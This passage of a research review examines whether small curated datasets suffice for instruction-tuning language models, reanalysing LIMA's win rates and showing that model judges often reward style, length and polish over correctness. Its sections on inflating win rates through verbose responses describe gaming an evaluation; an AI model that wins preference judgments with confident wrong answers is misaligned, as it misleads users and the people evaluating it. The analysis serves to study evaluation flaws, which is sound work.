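# Do small curated datasets suffice for aligning language models? How evaluation shaped the answer

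## What was claimed, and what do the terms mean?

Developers build an AI assistant in two stages. They first train a language model on a very large body of text, then on a far smaller set of examples of how an assistant should respond. The second stage is usually called alignment. Researchers have disputed how many examples this stage needs since Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *LIMA* that 1,000 carefully chosen ones could be enough. Other papers made similar claims for other kinds of training data, and critics responded. Much of the supporting evidence came from asking people, or another language model, which of two responses they preferred. These preferences can depend more on how a response looks than on whether it is true, so the dispute has also been about how to evaluate the models.

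In this debate, "alignment" means only the training that makes a model behave as an assistant, whereas in AI safety it covers the whole problem of getting a system to pursue what people intend. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) speak of "adapting" a model instead, to avoid the confusion.

### From pretrained model to assistant

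A pretrained model, or base model, has learned to predict the next token in a stretch of text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Doing this well across much of the web takes a good deal of knowledge, since the next word of a chemistry textbook is hard to guess without knowing some chemistry. But this training does not make the model an assistant. It may follow a request for a recipe with a second request, because that is often what comes next on a forum page. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) attributed this problem to the training objective, since predicting a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

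The first remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect instruction data, meaning prompts paired with example responses, and go on training the model on those. The mathematics hardly changes. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, add up the model's prediction error over the response alone, and training drives down the total:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i \in R} -\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

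Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th token, $p_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to it given the preceding tokens, and $R$ is the set of token positions in the response. If the sum ran over every position, this would be the ordinary pretraining loss. SFT therefore continues next-token prediction on different text, counting only the loss on the assistant's part. This alone makes it plausible that a small amount of SFT mostly changes which kind of text the model produces.

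Some instruction data comes from human writers and some from a stronger model. The twelve datasets that Wang and colleagues compared were all far larger than a thousand examples, ranging from about 15,000 (Dolly, which people wrote from scratch) to about 210,000 (Baize, which ChatGPT generated). Alpaca, which comes up often in this debate, has 52,002 examples, all generated by OpenAI's Davinci-003 model.

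Many developers then add preference data, which consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for which is better. Ouyang and colleagues used such labels to train a reward model, a second model that scores responses by predicting which ones a labeler would prefer. They then used reinforcement learning to train the assistant to produce responses with high scores. Some later methods skip the reward model and train the assistant on the pairs directly. The preferred response in a pair may still be poor, because the label only compares it with the other response, whereas the examples in an instruction dataset are supposed to be good.

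### Two ways to test an assistant

Suppose a user types: "A baker fills 5 trays with 12 rolls each, drops 8 rolls on the floor and packs the rest in bags of 4. How many bags does the baker fill?"

One assistant responds: "Great question! Let's work through this step by step. First, we find the total number of rolls: 5 × 12 = 60. Next, we divide by the number of rolls in each bag: 60 ÷ 4 = 15. So the baker fills 15 bags. Would you like to try a similar problem?"

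Another responds: "60 − 8 = 52, and 52 ÷ 4 = 13."

The first response is friendly, orderly and confident, but it is wrong because it still counts the dropped rolls. The second is curt but correct. The first is better only in style, which means length, layout, tone and confidence, as opposed to correctness.

A ground-truth benchmark separates the two. The test includes the correct answer, 13, and a program compares it with the final number in each response, so the friendly response scores zero. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a typical setup for competition mathematics. The prompt asks for the final answer in a box, a parser extracts it, and only an exact match with the official answer counts. For tests with free-form answers, the same paper uses a language model to mark responses. This is still a ground-truth test because the model checks each response against a fixed answer and does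 not judge which response is nicer.

A preference comparison puts both responses in front of a judge and asks which is better. The judge may be a person. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users send one prompt to two unnamed models and vote for the response they like. Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, studied a substitute, the model judge: a language model that picks the better of two responses or gives a single response a score. A judge who redoes the baker's sum will choose the curt response. A judge who does not may well choose the friendly one, and nothing in the basic procedure forces the check. (Zheng and colleagues also describe a variant that gives the judge a reference solution, which brings the exercise closer to a ground-truth test.)

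Preference comparisons are still useful because much of what people ask an assistant for, such as a travel plan or a letter to a landlord, has no single correct answer, and its quality depends partly on tone and layout. The problem arises when people treat results on such requests as a measure of general ability.

Preference tests are usually summarized by a win rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) defines it as 100 times the average probability, over all the test prompts, that the judge prefers the tested model's response to that of a fixed baseline model. A model compared with itself scores 50. Win rates from different papers can be hard to compare because papers may count ties differently. If an assistant wins on 40 prompts out of 100, ties on 20 and loses on 40, a paper could accurately report that it wins 40% of the time, that it wins 50% with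 each tie counted as half a win, or that its responses were equal or better in 60% of cases.

A few tests recur throughout the literature. These rest on preferences:

- AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, and a GPT-4-based judge compares each response with a baseline model's (at first Davinci-003, later GPT-4 Turbo). The version that Dubois and colleagues introduced adjusts the win rate for length.
- MT-Bench, from Zheng and colleagues, has 80 questions in eight categories, each with a follow-up question, for a person or a model judge to assess.
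- Arena-Hard, from Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, has 500 difficult prompts taken from Chatbot Arena users, and a model judge rates each response against a baseline model's on a five-point scale.

The others have answers, or conditions, that a program can check:

- MMLU, from Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, has nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects and aims to measure knowledge acquired in pretraining.
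- GSM8K, from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, has 8,500 grade-school word problems much like the baker's, about 1,000 of them kept for testing.
- IFEval, from Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, has 541 prompts with instructions a program can verify, such as a minimum number of words. A response can pass and still be false.
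- AIME is an American mathematics competition for strong school students, which, as *TeamTR* (2026) describes it, comes in two papers a year of 15 problems each, with whole-number answers from 0 to 999.

### The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis

In LIMA, Zhou and colleagues proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis to explain why a small dataset might work. It holds that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On the web, a joke, a quarrel, another question or a patient explanation can follow a question, and a pretrained model can produce any of them. On this view, alignment makes the model produce the patient explanation, using knowledge it already had.

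Zhou and colleagues themselves infer that if alignment is largely a matter of style, a rather small set of examples should be enough. The reasoning works because every example teaches the same style, whereas learning some unrelated facts helps little with learning others. The LIMA training set follows this logic, pairing varied prompts with responses in a uniform style. The inference also assumes that a pretrained model picks up a format quickly, which is not part of the hypothesis.

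The answer also depends a good deal on what "knowledge" and "capabilities" mean. If a model solves one problem in five before fine-tuning and four in five afterwards, one reader could conclude that fine-tuning exposed an existing capability, while another could conclude that it taught the model a new one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to undefined terms like these, and later work has tried to define them more precisely.

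In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) identify three claims in the hypothesis: that knowledge comes entirely from pretraining (stronger than LIMA's "almost entirely"), that later training is largely about style and adds no new capabilities, and that a small number of examples can saturate a model's performance on a task. Only the third is about the amount of data, and researchers can test it without settling where knowledge comes from.

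### Sufficiency, saturation and selection

Papers that report success with little data make different claims. The strongest is the sufficiency claim, that a small curated dataset produces a model as good as one trained on far more data. LIMA is the standard example. An experiment that supports this claim must start both models from the same pretrained model, because a strong starting point can hide a weak dataset. It must also test whatever the larger dataset was meant to teach, which may include mathematics or refusing dangerous requests as well as pleasant conversation. Because the claim is that there is no difference in quality, the test must be able to detect one. A test that uses too few prompts or judges responses mostly on style can miss a large gap in ability.

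LIMA also makes the saturation claim, that beyond a small set, adding more data of the same kind stops helping. Establishing this takes more than one comparison. It requires a series of models that differ only in the size of their training sets, and a score that levels off as the sets grow even though it has room to rise. The claim covers only data of the same kind, so the score might stay flat through another ten thousand forum answers and rise again once someone adds worked mathematics. Saturation also doesn't show that the small set is sufficient, because the model may have levelled off well below one trained on something else.

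The selection claim is that a carefully chosen subset beats the full dataset, or a random subset of the same size. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) made this claim in *AlpaGasus* for the 9,229 Alpaca examples that ChatGPT had rated most accurate. A win over the full dataset suggests that the discarded examples did harm, or perhaps that a shorter training run helped. Only a comparison with the random subset can show whether the selection method mattered. When a model selects the examples, a judge with similar preferences may favor the same features that got them selected, so the evidence should include a test that does not depend on those preferences.

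### Why the answer matters

Annotation is expensive. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors and used about 13,000 training prompts for SFT and 33,000 for the reward model. If the sufficiency claim is right, a small team could get by with a thousand examples and a good editor, though Zhou and colleagues concede in LIMA that constructing such examples takes considerable mental effort and is hard to scale up. Where saturation holds, it lets a team know when to stop buying data. Selecting the best 9,229 of 52,002 examples saves computing time, but someone still has to collect the full set.

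A team that stops at a thousand examples because its model did well on a preference test may release an assistant that sounds polished but gets the arithmetic about the baker's rolls wrong, an error that more data would have fixed.

The answer also affects what people believe alignment training does. Ouyang and colleagues wanted models that were helpful, honest and harmless. If the training only selects a format, refusal may be just another format that the model learns easily without losing any dangerous knowledge, and its honesty would depend largely on what it learned in pretraining. If the training also builds abilities, developers have to consider which abilities each dataset teaches, as well as which style.

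## What did the LIMA study measure?

The claim that small curated datasets suffice for alignment rests largely on LIMA ("Less Is More for Alignment"), a language model that Zhou and colleagues trained on 1,000 examples. They asked people to compare its responses with those of five other assistants. Nearly all the study's evidence consists of such comparisons, or of grades that the researchers or a language model gave to responses.

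### The thousand examples

Three quarters of the examples came from public websites, and the researchers wrote or adapted the rest.

| Source | Examples | Average response length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 |
| Reddit's r/WritingPrompts | 150 | 274 |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 50 | 92 |
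| Written by the researchers | 200 | 334 |

Of the 250 examples that Zhou and colleagues describe as written by hand, they took 50 from Super-Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks such as summarizing and paraphrasing, and edited them only slightly.

LIMA's training set had 1,000 examples after a great deal of sorting. From Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users vote on answers, Zhou and colleagues took highly rated questions and kept the top answer to each if it had a score of at least 10. They then dropped answers shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, as well as those that used the first person or referred to other answers. From wikiHow, a site of moderated how-to articles, they used the title as the prompt and the article as the response. They picked the Reddit stories by hand because the most upvoted Reddit posts tend to be jokes.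 Thousands of volunteers had therefore done much of the curation before the study began.

The number of examples also doesn't show how much text LIMA was trained on, which was about 750,000 tokens. Much of it came from wikiHow's long, orderly articles divided into steps. These made up only a fifth of the examples but roughly half of the response text, calculated from each source's number of examples and their average length.

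The researchers kept a uniform tone in their own 200 examples. Many of the responses acknowledge the question before answering it, because preliminary experiments suggested that a consistent format improved the model. They also included 13 harmful requests, each with a response that refuses at least part of it and explains why.

### Choosing a version by hand

The pretrained model was the version of Meta's LLaMA with 65 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Zhou and colleagues trained it for 15 passes through the thousand examples and saved versions along the way.

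Developers commonly decide when to stop training by watching perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. A rise usually means the model is memorizing its training examples. As training went on, LIMA's perplexity on 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange examples rose, but so did the grades ChatGPT gave its responses. Zhou and colleagues concluded that perplexity did not indicate response quality. Instead, they read responses to 50 development prompts kept out of the training set and picked a version from between the fifth and tenth passes through the training data.

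Perplexity can rise for harmless reasons, such as a model becoming too sure of one wording among several good ones, so the rise does not show that the responses became less accurate. But without perplexity as a guide, the researchers could measure progress only by how good a response seemed to its reader. Producing LIMA therefore took 50 development prompts and some expert judgment, in addition to the thousand training examples. The development prompts also came from the same researchers who had written 200 of the training examples, so they were a lenient test of whether the model could handle unfamiliar requests.

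### Five opponents

The main test used 300 prompts. A second group of researchers, who had been in contact with the first, wrote 230 of them, and the other 70 came from Reddit's r/AskReddit. LIMA faced five opponents as they stood in April 2023:

- Alpaca 65B, which Zhou and colleagues made by training the same LLaMA model on the 52,000 Alpaca examples
- DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning from human preferences
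- Google's Bard
- Anthropic's Claude
- OpenAI's GPT-4, then the strongest model available

Each assistant wrote one response to each prompt. Crowd workers saw LIMA's response beside another assistant's, in random order and without names, and chose which was significantly better, or that neither was. Zhou and colleagues then gave GPT-4 the same pairs with the same instructions. The table gives the results they plotted, as percentages of prompts on which LIMA won, tied and lost.

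| Opponent | Crowd workers: win / tie / loss | GPT-4 as judge: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53 / 21 / 26 | 64 / 19 / 17 |
| DaVinci003 | 44 / 21 / 35 | 54 / 23 / 23 |
| Bard | 33 / 25 / 42 | 27 / 26 / 47 |
| Claude | 24 / 22 / 54 | 14 / 23 / 63 |
| GPT-4 | 18 / 25 / 57 | 19 / 15 / 66 |

LIMA beat two opponents and lost to three under both judges. Its margins of victory and defeat were wider when GPT-4 was the judge.

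To check the judges, Zhou and colleagues had several of them label the same 50 pairs of responses. Two judges scored one point when they agreed and half a point when only one of them called a tie. Crowd workers scored 82% with each other and 78% with GPT-4. The half points inflate these figures a little, since two judges choosing at random among the three verdicts would score about 56%. The judges still agreed more than chance would predict, but two judges would also agree if neither checked the arithmetic in a response.

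The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's responses without comparing them with another model's. They rated half excellent, passed another 38% as meeting the prompt's requirements, and failed 12%. On 20 prompts of types missing from the training data, such as a request for a comedy sketch, they rated 45% of the responses excellent and failed 20%. LIMA evidently did more than copy the formats it had seen. But the graders had built LIMA themselves, and they did not grade any other assistant on the same scale.

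### Working through the 43%

In the abstract, Zhou and colleagues report that LIMA's responses were "either equivalent or strictly preferred to GPT-4 in 43% of cases". They kept the sentence when they published the study later that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The figure is correct and combines LIMA's wins (18%) with its ties (25%). LIMA lost the other 57% of comparisons, so people preferred GPT-4 about three times as often as they preferred LIMA.

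Adding ties to one side's wins raises that side's score. If the ties are counted for GPT-4 instead, the same votes make GPT-4 equivalent or preferred in 82% of cases. Alpaca, which LIMA clearly beat, was equivalent to or preferred over LIMA in 47% of cases, a higher score than LIMA's against GPT-4. "Equivalent" also overstates the result, because the workers had only said that neither response was *significantly* better.

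Some press coverage counted ties as wins for LIMA. The Decoder's *Meta's new LIMA language model reaches GPT-4 level* reported that evaluators preferred LIMA's answers to GPT-4's 43% of the time, more than twice the actual share.

A fairer summary has to do something with the ties. One option is to drop them and look only at the prompts with a winner:

$$\frac{18}{18+57} = 24\%$$

Another is to count each tie as half a win, which gives 18 + 12.5 = 30.5%. A critic on LessWrong, a discussion forum with a strong interest in AI risk, took a different route in the post *MetaAI*. Suppose that behind every verdict lies some strength of preference for LIMA, positive or negative, and that these strengths follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation 1. A judge declares LIMA better when the strength is above a threshold $\varepsilon$, declares GPT-4 better when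 it is below $-\varepsilon$, and otherwise calls a tie. If $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than $x$, then

$$\Phi(\mu-\varepsilon) = 0.18, \qquad \Phi(\mu+\varepsilon) = 0.18 + 0.25 = 0.43$$

Looking up the two values gives $\mu-\varepsilon = -0.915$ and $\mu+\varepsilon = -0.176$. Their average is $\mu = -0.546$, and $\Phi(-0.546)$ is 0.29. Under this model, the judges leaned at least slightly towards LIMA on 29% of prompts.

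These methods differ only in how they divide the 25 points of ties. Dropping the ties in effect gives LIMA 6 of those points, the bell curve gives it 11, and an even split gives it 12.5. It is impossible to tell from the votes which method is right, because nobody asked the workers which response they leaned toward when they called a tie. The choice of method matters little here, since all three put LIMA between 24% and 31% against GPT-4.

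The same steps for the other opponents give the following shares for LIMA, in percent.

| Opponent | Wins plus ties | Ties dropped | Ties halved | Normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 74 | 67 | 63.5 | 64 |
| DaVinci003 | 65 | 56 | 54.5 | 54 |
| Bard | 58 | 44 | 45.5 | 45 |
| Claude | 46 | 31 | 35 | 34 |
| GPT-4 | 43 | 24 | 30.5 | 29 |

LIMA lost to Bard by every count except the 58% figure, which Zhou and colleagues also put in the abstract. A reader could easily mistake that figure for a win because it is above 50%.

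LIMA beats Alpaca however one counts the ties. Without them, it wins 53 of 79 prompts, or 67%. Testing the sufficiency claim requires two assistants built on the same pretrained model, and of the five comparisons, only the one with Alpaca meets that requirement. GPT-4, Claude, Bard and DaVinci003 all had different pretraining, so LIMA may have lost to the first three because its base model was weaker and beaten DaVinci003 because its base model was stronger. Those four results are therefore weak evidence about the effect of the thousand examples.

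Most of the study's evidence for small datasets therefore comes from the comparison with Alpaca, in which people preferred the model trained on 1,000 carefully chosen examples to the one trained on 52,000. But the datasets differ in more than size, since Alpaca's training responses are machine-written and much shorter than LIMA's. The comparison doesn't show how LIMA would have done against the same LLaMA model trained on 52,000 good examples, or whether LIMA's answers were more often correct.

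### Sixteen times more data

The saturation claim comes from a separate experiment. Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller LLaMA model, with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples, then repeated the training with the dataset doubled each time, up to 32,000 examples. Each model wrote five responses to every test prompt, and ChatGPT graded them for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 6. The average grade did not improve, even with 16 times as much data.

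ChatGPT, the grader, could probably tell good models from bad ones, so poor grading is unlikely to explain the flat line. With 2,000 examples each, the model trained on filtered Stack Exchange answers scored 3.83 out of 6, the one trained on unfiltered answers from the same site scored 3.33, and the one trained on wikiHow articles, whose prompts are all "how to" questions, scored 3.49. ChatGPT could therefore register a difference of a third of a point, and there was plenty of room for scores above 3.83.

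The filters removed short answers, first-person answers and answers with few votes, so much of the half-point difference between filtered and unfiltered data may reflect style. The grading instructions also reserve the top grade for responses that use headings, bullet points or numbered lists, and none of the six grade descriptions mentions whether the response is correct. If the extra 30,000 answers had taught the model some chemistry or made its arithmetic more reliable, the grades might well have stayed the same.

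The result is narrow in other ways. The series starts at 2,000 examples because training the small model on 1,000 was less stable, so it provides no evidence about training on 1,000. Zhou and colleagues report no such series for the 65-billion-parameter model, which made the study famous. All the data in the series also came from Stack Exchange. Presenting the work in July 2023, first author Chunting Zhou explained the result by saying that more examples from the same site add no new kinds of task and do not improve quality.

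That is a sensible reading, and it makes the saturation claim much more modest than the title "Less Is More", since Zhou and colleagues did not train models on sets that grew in both number and variety of examples. The larger sets in this experiment neither hurt nor measurably improved the results, so the flat line does not mean that a smaller set is better. The introductory text *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) nevertheless teaches that LIMA improves generalization by focusing on a smaller set of examples.

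### Thirty conversations

The best evidence for the idea behind LIMA comes from a much smaller addition to its training data. Each of the original thousand examples has one prompt and one response, so none shows how to carry on a conversation. Zhou and colleagues tested LIMA in ten live conversations and graded each of its turns. It was surprisingly coherent, but it failed on 15 of 42 turns, and in six of the ten conversations it stopped following the user's requests within three exchanges.

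The researchers then collected 30 conversations, writing ten themselves and editing the rest from Stack Exchange comment threads. They trained a new model from the pretrained LLaMA on all 1,030 examples and held ten conversations with it, using the same opening prompts as before. The new model failed on 1 of 46 turns. The share of excellent turns rose from 45% to 76%, and the researchers judged the new model significantly better in seven conversations and equal in the other three.

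One of the published conversations shows what had changed. A user asks where the assistant would travel first in a time machine, and then asks it to turn the answer into a fictional essay. The original LIMA mostly repeats its earlier answer about the Moon landing. The version with 30 conversations writes a story set in ancient Egypt. (It then suggests a title about ancient astronauts and visiting aliens, although the story has neither, and concedes the point only when the user presses it.)

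The test had only ten conversations, and the people grading them had built both models. But the drop from 15 failures to 1 is large and fits the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis well. Thirty conversations are surely too few to teach a model how people talk to each other, so it must have known that already and only needed to be shown that the user wanted it to talk that way.

Formatting gave a similar result. Early versions of LIMA often did not follow requests for a particular structure, such as a summary in bullet points. Zhou and colleagues added six training examples with such requests. One, which Zhou described in the July talk, was a review of a paper under four set headings. LIMA could then write a marketing plan with all the sections a user had listed, although the training data contained no marketing plans. They tried this on only a few prompts and did not score the results.

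Both results support adding a few examples of the right kind. They are also some evidence against the claim that a thousand examples are enough, since the original thousand were not enough for conversation and an earlier set of 994 was not enough for structured documents. The researchers found each gap because they happened to test for it.

### The missing benchmarks

The LessWrong post *MetaAI* mainly criticized the LIMA study for what it did not test. The critic checked every reference in the paper to confirm that Zhou and colleagues had run no standard benchmarks, such as MMLU for knowledge, and called this very unusual. The critic argued that users care whether an assistant can pass a medical exam or write code that meets a specification, and that a vote between two responses is a poor proxy for either.

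The critic also objected that a win rate measures how often one response is better, not how bad the other one is. An assistant that gives slightly better responses most of the time but abuses the user one time in ten would win easily. According to the critic, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback largely to make those rare, bad responses rarer, so a test of average preference is likely to miss its benefit.

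One reader of the post thought the critique was overstated and guessed that human evaluation is generally better than most benchmarks, because test questions leak into training data and some benchmarks contain wrong or useless items. Another reader noted that MMLU measures capabilities that alignment training is unlikely to improve. The critic agreed, but replied that MMLU was only an example of using the standard test for whatever one wants to measure.

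These points about benchmarks are fair in general, but they do not justify the study's conclusion. Flaws in benchmarks are a reason to run several of them alongside the human votes. If fine-tuning hardly changes MMLU scores, LIMA and Alpaca 65B should score almost the same, as the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis predicts. Running MMLU on both models would have been an easy way to test the hypothesis. Soon afterward, *LIMIT* (Jha et al., 2023) used both benchmarks and model-judged comparisons to evaluate other small training sets.

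The first commenter also argued that GPT-4 was an exceptionally hard opponent, and that competing with it at all means more than beating a model trained with similar resources. That is a good reason not to fault LIMA for losing 57% of the comparisons, but also not to treat the other 43% as evidence that a thousand examples suffice, because nobody can tell how much of the gap came from GPT-4's pretraining and how much from its alignment. The critic overreached in the same way when replying that the results suggest fine-tuning is much worse than reinforcement learning, since DaVinci003 was also trained with reinforcement learning and lost to LIMA.

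Zhou and colleagues were more careful about LIMA's limits than the abstract might suggest. In the paper, they acknowledge that good examples take effort to write, that LIMA is less robust than commercial assistants, and that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt can often produce a weak response. In the July talk, Zhou added that LIMA was still weak at coding and mathematics because the pretrained model had seen too little of either and the thousand examples included few good ones on those subjects. In other words, this particular thousand was not enough for mathematics and code. Zhou also said that truthfulness is hard to assess without expert annotators when questions require specialist knowledge. The 300-prompt comparison had relied on crowd workers and GPT-4.

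## Do model judges reward style over correctness?

GPT-4 favored LIMA over Alpaca by a wider margin than the LIMA study's crowd workers did when judging the same pairs of responses. Neither GPT-4 nor the workers had an answer key. Researchers have since tested model judges more directly by comparing their verdicts with known answers and by changing one feature of a response at a time to measure how much the score changes.

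### How a judged benchmark produces a score

Arena-Hard is one of the more elaborate judged benchmarks. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, describe its procedure, which runs as follows:

1. The model under test responds to the 500 prompts. A baseline model, by default an early version of GPT-4, has already done the same.
2. The judge, by default a later version of GPT-4, receives one prompt, the two responses under the labels A and B, and a set of instructions. It has to write its own answer first, compare both responses with that answer and correct any mistakes. Then it considers whether each response is helpful, relevant, concise and, where the prompt calls for it, creative.
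3. The judge ends with one of five verdicts, which run from A being significantly better, through a tie, to B being significantly better.
4. The judge sees the same pair again in the opposite order, because some judges favor whichever response comes first. This gives 1,000 verdicts per model.
5. A program converts the verdicts into a score with the Bradley–Terry model. This assigns each assistant a strength $s$, chosen so that the probability of model $m$ beating baseline $b$ is $1/(1+e^{-(s_m-s_b)})$. Repeating the calculation on random resamples of the verdicts gives a margin of error.

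AlpacaEval is simpler. Its judge sees each pair only once, in random order, and the score is a plain win rate.

Neither procedure uses a known correct answer. The Arena-Hard instructions mention mistakes but let the judge decide how much to weigh them against a pleasant tone or a thorough layout. When Feuer and colleagues changed parts of the procedure, dropping the judge's own answer or the second ordering hardly affected the scores, while rewording the instructions or choosing another baseline affected them more. When they replaced the prompts with questions from nontechnical Reddit forums such as AskHistorians, the models ranked in much the same order. The judge may be responding to a writing style that each model keeps across topics, although a model that is better at everything would also keep its rank.

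### Winning with wrong answers

In the clearest reversal on record, Raghavendra and colleagues trained one copy of Llama-3 8B, a pretrained model from Meta, on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions from the training portion of GSM8K. They measured both models' accuracy on the GSM8K test questions. They also had GPT-4o compare the two models' responses, using the LIMA study's instructions for judges. They repeated the experiment with SubQA, whose questions take two steps to answer, such as identifying the woman who played a certain film character and then the government position she held.

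| Test | Accuracy, LIMA data | Accuracy, task data | GPT-4o prefers LIMA model | GPT-4o prefers task model | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% | 14.2% |
| SubQA | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% | 23% |

On GSM8K, the model trained on maths was right three times as often as the other and won about one comparison in 400.

These figures imply that GPT-4o often chose a wrong answer over a right one. The maths model's accuracy was 31.8 points higher, so it was right and the LIMA model wrong on at least 31.8% of questions. GPT-4o preferred the LIMA model's answer on all but 15.6% of questions. Even if the maths model alone was right on all of that 15.6%, GPT-4o preferred a wrong answer to a right one on at least 16% of the test. GPT-4o could probably solve the problems itself, since they are grade-school maths.

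The calculation assumes that the benchmark marked both models fairly, which the answer format gives some reason to doubt. The GSM8K training solutions end with four hash marks and the final number. If the marking program used the hash marks to locate the final answer, the LIMA model may have lost credit for correct answers, because none of its training examples ended that way. Raghavendra and colleagues do not specify how the program found the final number.

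Their analysis of errors puts a rough limit on this effect. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 maths examples, but reasoning errors kept falling. Their fitted curve for Llama-3 8B gives about 36% accuracy with 100 maths examples and 48% with 1,000, so about 12 points of improvement came after the model had learned the format. The remaining 20 points of the gap could come from format, reasoning or both. If format explains all 20, the LIMA model's true accuracy would be near 35%, and the 16% estimate would no longer hold. Even then, the maths model would have been the more accurate of the two, though it won only one comparison in 400.

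Format matters less on SubQA, where GPT-4o marked each response against an answer key and accepted different wording. The task-trained model was also more accurate on this 100-question test, and this time the judge preferred it. One possible reason is that the SubQA training responses look more like an assistant's, with a statement that the solution will go step by step and a full sentence at the end giving the answer. GPT-4o may have favored style on both tests, with the more accurate model also having the favored style on SubQA. The experiment can't show whether GPT-4o chose that model for its style or its accuracy.

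Both models in each comparison had trained on about 1,000 examples, so the reversal is evidence against the judge rather than against small datasets. A researcher who saw only the win rates would have concluded that LIMA's examples were better training data for maths.

### What moves the verdict

Feuer and colleagues studied which qualities a judge weighs most. They rewrote the Arena-Hard instructions so that the judge compared the two responses on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving an overall verdict. They scored a group of assistants this way, most of them built on Llama-3 8B, and correlated the assistants' scores on each criterion with their overall scores. A correlation of 1 means the criterion predicts the overall score exactly, and 0 means it doesn't help predict it. The correlations are averaged across GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude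 3.5 Sonnet as judges.

| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

One of the small fine-tuned models ranked above a version of GPT-4. Feuer and colleagues attribute this to responses that were "verbose, didactic, blandly polite" regardless of the prompt.

The near-perfect correlation for style is weaker evidence of a style bias than it seems. The correlation for correctness is also high, at 0.881, and the correctness score is only the judge's opinion of what is correct. The judge gave all the scores in one reply, so they may largely reflect a single overall impression. The top-ranked model was blandly polite and hardly fit the instructions' definition of good style, which was varied and friendly, without generic introductions or long lists. Feuer and colleagues also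 ran a factor analysis, which looks for common causes behind several scores, on 12,000 of GPT-4o's judgments. Correctness, completeness and style all depended strongly, and about equally, on the same factor. The judge may base its verdict on style, or it may form an overall impression of a response and then score its style to match.

Altering the responses is a better way to establish cause. Feuer and colleagues changed the responses of their top-scoring fine-tuned model in one respect at a time and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. Making the wording repetitive and bland reduced the model's score by 8%, and adding a factual error to each response reduced it by 13%. Compressing the responses reduced it by 63%, and making them sarcastic reduced it by 96%.

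However, these alterations differ greatly in size. For the factual errors, the researchers changed one fact per response by hand. Their published sample is a long plan for a chatbot that answers questions about spreadsheets and PDF files, in which a single line now advises the reader to make sure the data is *not* in a consistent format. A human reader could easily miss the change. The sarcastic version mocks the user in almost every line, because the researchers told the rewriting model to annoy the reader. The concise version lost helpful tips as well as padding. The experiment therefore shows that the judge was lenient about an isolated error, but it doesn't show that the judge would choose a polite response that is false over a rude one that is true.

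The penalty for brevity is harder to defend. The judge was told not to favor longer responses, and that short answers typically score higher on correctness and conciseness. Compressing the model's responses still lowered its score by nearly two thirds.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) found in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that GPT-4 did penalize more thoroughly flawed responses. They prompted GPT-4 to give illogical, biased, self-contradictory or toxic responses containing about as much information as its normal ones, then had it compare the two kinds. The flawed responses won far fewer than half of the comparisons. Some superficial tricks also fail. When Feuer and colleagues added academic references to a model's responses to make them look authoritative, the model's score fell by about half, and the judge, GPT-4o mini, often called the references unnecessary.

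Feuer and colleagues used only one judged benchmark, Arena-Hard, and scored the altered responses with only one judge, an inexpensive model. They advise against assuming that every judged benchmark has the same biases. They also found that accuracy on tests with known answers rose with the size of the instruction dataset, but Arena-Hard scores did not.

### Correcting for length

Length is the easiest feature of style to exploit. When Dubois and colleagues told a GPT-4 model to answer in as much detail as possible, its AlpacaEval win rate rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they told it to be as concise as possible while giving all the necessary information, the win rate fell to 22.9%. Hu and colleagues wrote a prompt that asks for detailed, relevant and logical responses. On prompts from the LIMA study, it raised GPT-3.5's win rate against GPT-4 from 10% to 37% without any training. Training on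 a small dataset can also raise win rates if the dataset's responses are long. LIMA's responses were much longer than Alpaca's, and some researchers have since chosen training examples by length alone.

Dubois and colleagues' correction estimates what the win rate would have been if both models' responses had been equally long. They fit a regression to the judge's verdicts, in which the probability that the judge prefers model $m$ to baseline $b$ on prompt $x$ is

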